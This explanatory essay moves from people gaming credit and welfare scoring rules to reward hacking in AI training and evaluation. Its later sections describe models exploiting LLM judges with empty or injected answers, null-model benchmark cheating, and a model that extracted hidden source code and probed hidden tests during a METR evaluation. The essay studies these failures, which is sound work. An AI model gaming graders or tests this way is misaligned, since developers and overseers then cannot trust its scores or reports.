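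Researchers worked with the government to add two questions to its 2015 census of poorer households, which covered 25 million homes. A random draw decided whether each of the 34 provinces got a question about flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms in the house, and whether it got one about active SIM cards or modern toilets. The government never used the answers in its formula, but households had no way of knowing that.

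About six months later, a separate national survey asked about all four items. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, households were 16% less likely to report owning a flat-screen television, a drop of 1.7 percentage points. The survey had nothing to do with benefits, so people seem to have hidden televisions as a precaution. The other three questions made no detectable difference. A year later, the television effect had disappeared.

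The team then checked whether people really had fewer televisions. Sales records from a market research firm, covering most of the market, showed no decline. Sales would have had to fall by 62% to explain the drop in reported ownership, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 6%. At least 94% of the drop must therefore have come from what people told the interviewer. The drop itself is a little less certain, because without the researchers' statistical adjustments for differences between provinces, it is no longer significant after a correction for testing four questions at once.

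The team speculates that only televisions mattered partly because a television is a clearer sign of wealth than a SIM card. When they rebuilt the government's formula with the new items included, denying that they owned a television raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. The team also suggests that a television is easy to hide under a sheet, whereas an interviewer who walks through the house will see the rooms and the toilet.

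Cofone and Strandburg expect changed behavior to be a bigger worry than false information, because lenders can ask for documents. In Indonesia, false information was the bigger problem, since people have no document to prove that they don't own a television. People do change their behavior when a rule gives them a strong enough reason and an inspector can see the result. Banerjee and colleagues note that England and Scotland once taxed houses by their number of windows, a very simple rule that was easy to check, and owners boarded up their windows.

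Indonesia's government fits its formula to survey data, so the formula is, strictly speaking, a learned model. The experiment therefore provides evidence about inputs that people can hide, but it doesn't show that handwritten rules are worse.

### Rules that can't take in a new fact

The care assessor in Arkansas who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems had answered the question correctly, but the form had no place to record the amputation. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that this rigidity also makes errors harder to correct. A loan officer can listen to an applicant who points out an error in her credit file, while an online form may give her no way to raise it. Programmers can also introduce mistakes when they turn a written policy into code, or fill gaps in the policy with decisions of their own.

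Grace could run into the same problem. Suppose she has worked as a bookkeeper for ten years, but her last employer went bankrupt 14 months ago. The points table gives her 14 points for time in her job, though a person would see that she has worked steadily. A learned model of phone records is no better, since it also has a fixed list of inputs.

A language model that reads a letter from Grace could take the bankruptcy into account. But a model that accepts any relevant fact an applicant writes down can also respond to irrelevant praise and hidden instructions. Human discretion has a similar weakness, as the Colombian officials had plenty of control over what went into the files. The lender could let staff correct a file only when a document supports the change. That would keep most of the protection against gaming, and it would help Grace if her old employer's records survive.

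### Is it simplicity or checking that protects?

In the cases so far, gaming is more closely related to how easily people can alter the inputs than to how many inputs there are. The rules in Nairobi used at most three inputs, and people gamed them. Indonesian households hid televisions but not rooms. Canada's open mortgage criteria, which rest on inputs that are hard to fake, haven't led to much gaming, according to Cofone and Strandburg. The malware detectors that Simonetto and colleagues tested used thousands of features that were hard to alter separately, and the detectors held up well under attack.

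No study has varied the number of inputs separately from how hard they are to fake, so this is only a pattern across different settings. Televisions and rooms, for example, differ in more than how easy they are to hide. But simple rules probably help mainly by making checks affordable.

Checking income also excludes people. Banerjee and colleagues point out that in many poorer countries most people work in farming or informal jobs and have no verifiable record of their income. A lender that insists on payslips turns all of them away, including those who would repay. Lenders became interested in phone records partly because so many borrowers have nothing else to show.

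### Using only inputs that affect the outcome

Instead of limiting the number of inputs, a lender could keep only the causal ones, meaning those that affect repayment. Góis and colleagues prove two results about this approach. Suppose everyone who earns over $2,500 a month repays, everyone who earns under $1,500 defaults, and repayment in between depends on something the lender can't observe, such as help from relatives. The lender sets its cut-off at $2,500. If everyone in the middle band is able and willing to earn up to $1,000 more to get the loan, they all reach the cut-off and become safe borrowers, so the lender makes no mistakes.

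Góis and colleagues prove that such a cut-off exists for any number of causal features, as long as the uncertain region is limited and people are able to leave it. The rule also keeps working if applicants later become willing to put in more effort. If the lender rewarded education as well, some applicants would take a course instead of earning more, and a few of them would default.

Their other result covers the more realistic case in which luck always plays some part in repayment. They use a loss that heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. A causal-only model fitted to past borrowers has a bounded expected loss however people respond to it, whereas the loss of a model that uses every feature can grow without limit. But a lender using the causal-only model gives up the useful information in the other features, even if nobody games them.

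They tested the theory mostly on artificial data, where they knew which feature was causal, whereas a real lender would have to find out. The theory also assumes that people change the feature itself. If Grace takes on more hours, she can afford the repayments, but if she edits her payslip, only the record changes. Björkegren and colleagues make a related objection to rules that admit only approved inputs. Such rules treat those inputs as impossible to manipulate, but people can manipulate most behaviours with some effort or expense.

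### Adding audits

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) considers a lender whose applicants can fake features, for example by editing a payslip. The lender chooses the scoring rule, how often to check each feature, and what happens to people it catches faking. Earlier models mostly let the lender choose only the scoring rule, so it could respond to a feature that people can fake only by giving it less weight or dropping it.

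In their example, an applicant falls one unit short of approval and can close the gap in four ways. Being approved is worth 1 to her and being caught is worth −1, so getting caught leaves her 2 worse off than getting away with it. The total expected cost of faking is its direct cost plus 2 times the chance of detection.

| How she closes the gap | Direct cost | Full price with a 5% chance of detection | Full price with a 40% chance of detection |
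|---|---|---|---|
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Earn more income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake her income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake her savings | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant lies about her savings when the lender makes few checks and earns the credential when it makes more, even though the scoring rule and her costs are the same in both cases. A check rate of 20% is enough, rather than 40%, because faking her savings then costs 0.6, the same as the credential, and she no longer gains by lying. The lender can then put a feature that people could easily fake back into the score, which helps applicants whose savings are real.

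An applicant's choice depends only on the detection rate multiplied by the loss from being caught, so a lender could check rarely and punish harshly. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show why this is bad for everyone else. Audits sometimes flag honest people, and a lender that doesn't bear the harm of a false accusation will prefer harsh penalties and few checks, while someone weighing everybody's interests would prefer lighter penalties and more checks. They also find that more auditing helps only until there is just enough to deter faking, after which it mostly adds false accusations.

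This analysis is theoretical and uses no data from real applicants. It assumes that people know the audit rate and that their chance of being caught depends on which features they fake, not on how far they exaggerate. The second assumption probably makes large lies look safer than they are.

### What stricter rules cost honest applicants

A lender that can't check its inputs may raise its cut-off to allow for gaming. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines social burden as the average cost that people who deserve approval must bear to get it. The paper proves that when changing the features has no effect on the outcome being predicted, any rule that does better for the institution against gaming puts at least as large a burden on these people as the rule it replaces, and disadvantaged groups can suffer most.

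The earlier example of good and bad borrowers, in which the lender raised its cut-off by 1 to undo the effect of gaming, shows how large the burden can be.

| Good borrowers | Cut-off at 0 | Cut-off at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved without doing anything | 84% | 50% |
| Approved only if they raise their score by up to 1 | 14% | 34% |
| Out of reach | 2% | 16% |
| Average cost of reaching the cut-off, if each point costs 1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

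The average burden is nearly five times as large. For a good borrower who refuses to game or doesn't know how, the chance of rejection rises from 16% to 50%. If everyone games, the lender's error rate doesn't reflect either increase.

Góis and colleagues argue that stricter rules can leave applicants better off when the inputs are causal, because some people switch from gaming to real improvement and others avoid a loan they would have defaulted on. Whether applicants gain overall depends on how much a default hurts them. Suppose approval is worth 1 to each applicant and the stricter rule adds 0.05 to the average applicant's costs. It moves 10% of applicants from gaming to improvement, spares 5% a loan they would have defaulted on, and denies approval to another 5% who would have repaid. By their formula, applicants gain overall only if the harm from a default exceeds (0.05 + 0.10) ÷ 0.15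 = 1, the value of approval. This is plausible for a mortgage but less so for a $50 phone loan.

### What the lender should weigh

Whichever system the lender uses, the system will eventually need repair. Staff can fix the points table by editing a line, but applicants may then move their effort elsewhere. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admissions tests during the pandemic. Families spent less on test preparation and more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In the paper's simulations, a college that anticipates such shifts accepts slightly worse decisions this year to reduce gaming next year.

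The table compares Grace's two possible lenders, one with the points table and one with the model of phone records.

| | Points table | Learned model of phone records |
|---|---|---|
| Size of small-change effects | About two points for a 5% raise and an extra month in the job | Can be very large if many inputs are free to change, and much smaller if each change takes effort |
| Ease of reading the rule | An applicant can work out exactly what she needs | Hard to read, but borrowers can learn tricks from each other |
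| Cost of faking inputs | High if the lender phones the employer, low if it accepts a photo of a payslip | Low for texts, higher for incoming calls and for how much behaviour varies |
| Visibility of gaming | Applicants bunch just above 60 points, and copied answers stand out | Applicants may bunch just above 80%, but it's hard to tell which inputs they changed |
| Ease of repair | Quick to edit, though applicants may turn to another input | The lender must refit it, and the new version may reward something else that is easy to fake |

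The points table does better on most rows, but its advantage on the cost of faking depends on whether anyone checks the documents. Suppose the loan is worth $100 to Grace, and earning $400 more a month or waiting four months would cost her more than that. A forged payslip costs $20, so forging gains her $80 if it works. If the lender catches her, she loses the loan and is barred from future ones, which costs her another $150. Getting caught therefore leaves her $250 worse off than getting away with it, so the lender needs to catch at least 80 ÷ 250 = 32% of forgeries to deter her.

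Checks like this help the phone-based lender much less. If Grace sends forty pointless texts to her cousin, the phone company's records will correctly show all forty.

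## What changes when the one being scored is an AI system?

Developers use scores to train AI models and to rank the finished ones. Some scores come from hand-written checks. An exact-match check compares an answer with a reference answer character by character, and a unit test runs code and checks its output. Other scores come from learned graders. A reward model is a neural network fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, and an LLM judge is a language model that reads an answer and scores it. Developers therefore face the same choice as Grace's lender, between rules that people wrote and a model fitted to data. But the one being scored is now an AI system, which can try far more variants than any person could.

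### How training finds a grader's mistakes

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models on scores. In each of many rounds, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and a program adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Nothing in the procedure separates good answers from bad ones that the grader overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises because the model exploits the grader's mistakes.

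*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an LLM judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias, and random noise. The bias is credit for irrelevant features such as length or flattery. Noise that changes from one marking to the next mostly averages out over many answers, but the bias rewards the same features every time, so training reinforces them.

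Training an AI system on a grader's scores can quickly make a rare, wrongly scored answer common. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses an idealised form of this training, in which an answer's new probability is its old probability times e^(t × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger t means stronger training. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is an empty phrase that the grader wrongly scores at 1, and every other answer scores 0.5. The phrase then makes up 1.5% of answers at t = 10, 69% at t = 20 and 99.7% at t = 30.

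The model ends up close to the best response without having to know the grader's weights or intend to cheat. Unlike a borrower, it also faces no penalty for changing its behaviour unless developers add one, usually by limiting how far the model may drift from its original behaviour. They measure the drift by KL divergence, which is zero when the old and new versions give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities move apart.

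Searching for better prompts creates the same pressure without changing any weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case in which an altered prompt raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected wording, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

### A true score that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, has the best-known measurements of how far developers can push a model against an imperfect grader. Asking people to mark every answer would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model to score well on one of the smaller reward models, and tracked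 the large one's score as the true score.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the small grader scores highest. In both cases the small grader's score kept climbing, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true score fitted these curves:

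best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the grader. Roughly, α sets how much the true score gains at first, and β sets how much the grader's mistakes then lower it. For best-of-n, the drift depends only on n, since the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses an invented grader with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers drawn per prompt | d | Gain in true score |
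|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With this grader, keeping the best of 22,000 answers is no better than keeping the best of six. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it still held up to 60,000, which is better evidence than if they had fitted it to all the data afterward. Their formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

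Larger graders had a smaller β, so the true score kept rising for longer. More training data also helped, although graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model five times as large exploited the grader no more than the smaller one did, and its true score peaked after almost the same amount of drift. Penalising drift had a similar effect to stopping the training early and gave no lasting gain in the true score for a given amount of drift.

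Random error in the grader can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the grader's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. If the noise varies as much as the true score, each extra point from the grader brings half a point of real improvement on average, so the true score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the grader's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the grader will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The lender whose past loans all followed a harvest has the same problem with phone top-ups.

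Later work found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, and cites theoretical results under which it is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods.

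Optimising against an imperfect grader doesn't inevitably do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a grader which adds the same constant to every score is wrong about every answer but still ranks them perfectly, so picking the answer it scores highest can't do harm. It also cites an analysis in which the true score may rise steadily, fall at once, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The damage depends on whether the grader's errors favour the answers that optimisation finds.

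Aouad and colleagues returned to the 2022 set-up with a stand-in judge of 70 billion parameters and graders of up to 4 billion. They found that the highest achievable gain grows roughly as √(min(log M, K)), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and K is the limit on drift. This is because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the training data contain no information about the rest. If the answers' true quality follows a bell curve, the best of N answers lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, a number that grows very slowly with N.

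They varied M from 600 to 300,000. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains when the labels were clean, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had flipped a third of them. For the smallest grader, plain log M fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. For a developer, the safe amount of drift therefore also grows only with the logarithm of the data. Another AI model supplied the "true" score here too, so neither study covers cases where the human judges are mistaken.

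### Training against a language model judge

Many tasks have no single right answer, so developers now give an LLM judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "mentions the main side effects". The score is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. A rubric is much like the points table, except that a language model decides whether each line applies.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). During training they regularly showed the same answers to a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, they counted how often all three panel members rejected that credit.

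| Training judge and subject | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit, before training | New credit that the panel rejected, during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The two columns have different denominators, all verdicts in the first and only new credit in the second. Even so, a judge that seemed tolerable on the untrained model's answers gave most of its new credit by mistake during training. A lender who tests a model on past borrowers is falsely reassured in the same way.

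HealthBench, a separate medical test, confirmed the loss of quality. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak judge made about seven times as many that training exploited. About a third of the time, for instance, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion.

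A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After a model was trained with the stronger judge, strong judges using the rubric preferred it to the original, but strong judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model supplied what the rubric rewarded, and its answers became more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and his co-authors call this a limit of rubric design.

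Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence and tested a remedy that takes little extra compute. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the models' answers to questions from a different test. For the largest model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. A fixed bias in either judge would shift all its scores by the same amount, which could create a gap between the judges but couldn't make their scores diverge, so divergence is a better warning sign than the size of the gap.

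The remedy is to drop a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. Then a trick that satisfies one common criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary to look "well-organised", earns credit less reliably. The table shows the stronger judge's average score for the 8-billion-parameter model late in training.

| Criteria dropped | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
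| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria left the peak about the same and slowed the decline. On science questions the model still lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points when none were dropped. In one of the twelve comparisons across model sizes and subjects, dropping criteria made no difference. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so the comparison among them stays fair. A lender that scored each applicant on a random half of its criteria would find the practice much harder to defend.

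Developers can also stop training when the true score peaks, if they can detect the peak. The stronger judge in the rubric experiment costs 20 times as much as the training judge, so the team could afford it only for periodic checks. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no judge. They have the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

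Using the newest models as judges reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well many frontier models check detailed criteria for research and coding tasks, and found that "substantial noise remains". Taking a majority vote over several verdicts consistently helped, but each extra vote helped less.

### Graders that accept empty answers

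Some graders make mistakes that no person would. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one discovered when a training run collapsed. The answers from the model being trained had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and consisted of stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked these correct even though it had been given the reference answer.

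They then tried ten such empty answers on a range of judges, using questions from five collections. Some of the answers were stock phrases, and others were only a punctuation mark or a blank space. GPT-4o accepted a blank space as correct for 35.9% of school arithmetic problems. General-Verifier, a model built to check answers, accepted it for 66.8% of problems from a harder mathematics collection.

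| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst single combination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Retrained 32-billion-parameter judge | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Retrained 7-billion-parameter judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Zhao and his co-authors made the last two judges by adding 20,000 examples to an existing set of 160,000 marked answers. Each new example was only the opening sentence of a solution, labelled "wrong". None of them matched the ten test answers, so the judges had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. The judges also kept their ordinary accuracy, and the smaller one agreed with human markers as closely as GPT-4o did. But the test answers still closely resembled the training examples, and the team left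 misleading text at the end of an answer to future work.

Other remedies were less reliable. Among Qwen judges of different sizes, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters best combined accuracy with resistance to manipulation, and the largest were easy to fool. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question, so that the judge only compared the answer with the reference, cut the larger judge's rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Many of those questions are also hard to mark without seeing them.

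*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, shows that the weakness goes beyond these ten answers. Automated searches for short strings that a judge favours pushed false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, which the review calls an upper bound. More realistic strings added to an answer produced rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges built from Llama models and at most 23% on those built from Qwen and Gemma. In up to 77.9% of cases, simple patterns fooled judges that write out a verdict, while judges that only output a score stayed robust.

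Strict graders can also reject many correct answers. One grader in the review accepts 2.0% of wrong answers but rejects 39.2% of correct ones. Adding more judges gives less protection than it would if they were independent, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. According to the review, nine frontier judges are worth about two independent votes.

### A fixed answer at the top of the rankings

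Learned judges also rank finished models. Several public benchmarks have an LLM judge compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, or score them out of ten, and ranking high is good publicity for a new model. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a "null model" that returned the same text for every question.

| Benchmark | Best verified score from a real model | Fixed answer |
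|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 57.5% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.96 | 9.55 |

The lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, the fixed answer also beat an unverified entry that had reached 78.5%. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark adjusts win rates for length. This correction for one kind of gaming made another kind more rewarding, because the fixed answer was short. Before the adjustment, the fixed answer's win rate was 76.9%, slightly below the best unverified entry's 77.6%.

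Fixed answers consisting of self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, where the judge was a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. The text that succeeded instead made the judge misidentify which parts of its input were answers, and an automated search then improved that text without access to the benchmark's questions. This is prompt injection, which also lets hidden text influence models that screen people's documents.

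No published study seems to have retested the fixed answer on current judges. The closest evidence is the large test of AI reviewers, in which hidden instructions still worked on models released in 2026. It is unclear whether newer judges resist the fixed answer.

### Hand-written checks fail differently

An exact-match check would never accept a blank space in place of "42", but it can reject a correct answer in a form its author didn't expect, such as 1/2 where the reference is 0.5. Zhao and his co-authors compared a hand-written mathematics checker with learned judges on a benchmark of answers that people had marked. The hand-written checker was right 66.95% of the time, and o1, one of the learned judges, 95.70%. On a harder set the figures were 76.00% and 88.80%.

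In training, accepting a wrong answer can do more harm than rejecting a correct one. If a check rejects a correct answer because of its form, the model loses some credit and tends to learn the accepted form, which does little harm. If a grader accepts an empty answer, the model can get full marks without doing the task. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally, so a more accurate grader can be worse to train against.

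Combining string matching with an LLM judge can work well for labelling existing answers, but in a training run the combination would be no harder to fool than the judge alone. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) labelled answers by string matching first, then sent mismatches and unclear cases to an LLM judge, and found over 95% agreement with human markers on 100 of the judge's verdicts. The judge was Llama 3 70B, which accepted empty answers about 80% of the time in tests by Zhao and colleagues. In a training run, an empty answer would fail the string match and go straight to the judge.

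Models can also game hand-written checks by gaining access to the check or its answers. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

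METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it counts the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
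| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Cheating that METR missed would inflate the same figure. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR used the general trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI shared to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond the state of the art.

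GPT-5.6 Sol exploited weak security around a fixed check, not brittleness, since no learned grader was overreacting to a small change. Similarly, the points table is only as reliable as the lender's checks on payslips. METR also thinks the prompts and exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so a developer may be able to reduce cheating without changing the tests.

METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. It would be more worried if a later model seemed to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. If a monitor's findings are used in training, the monitor becomes another grader, and the model can learn to exploit its mistakes. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training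 would push the model to conceal its intentions.
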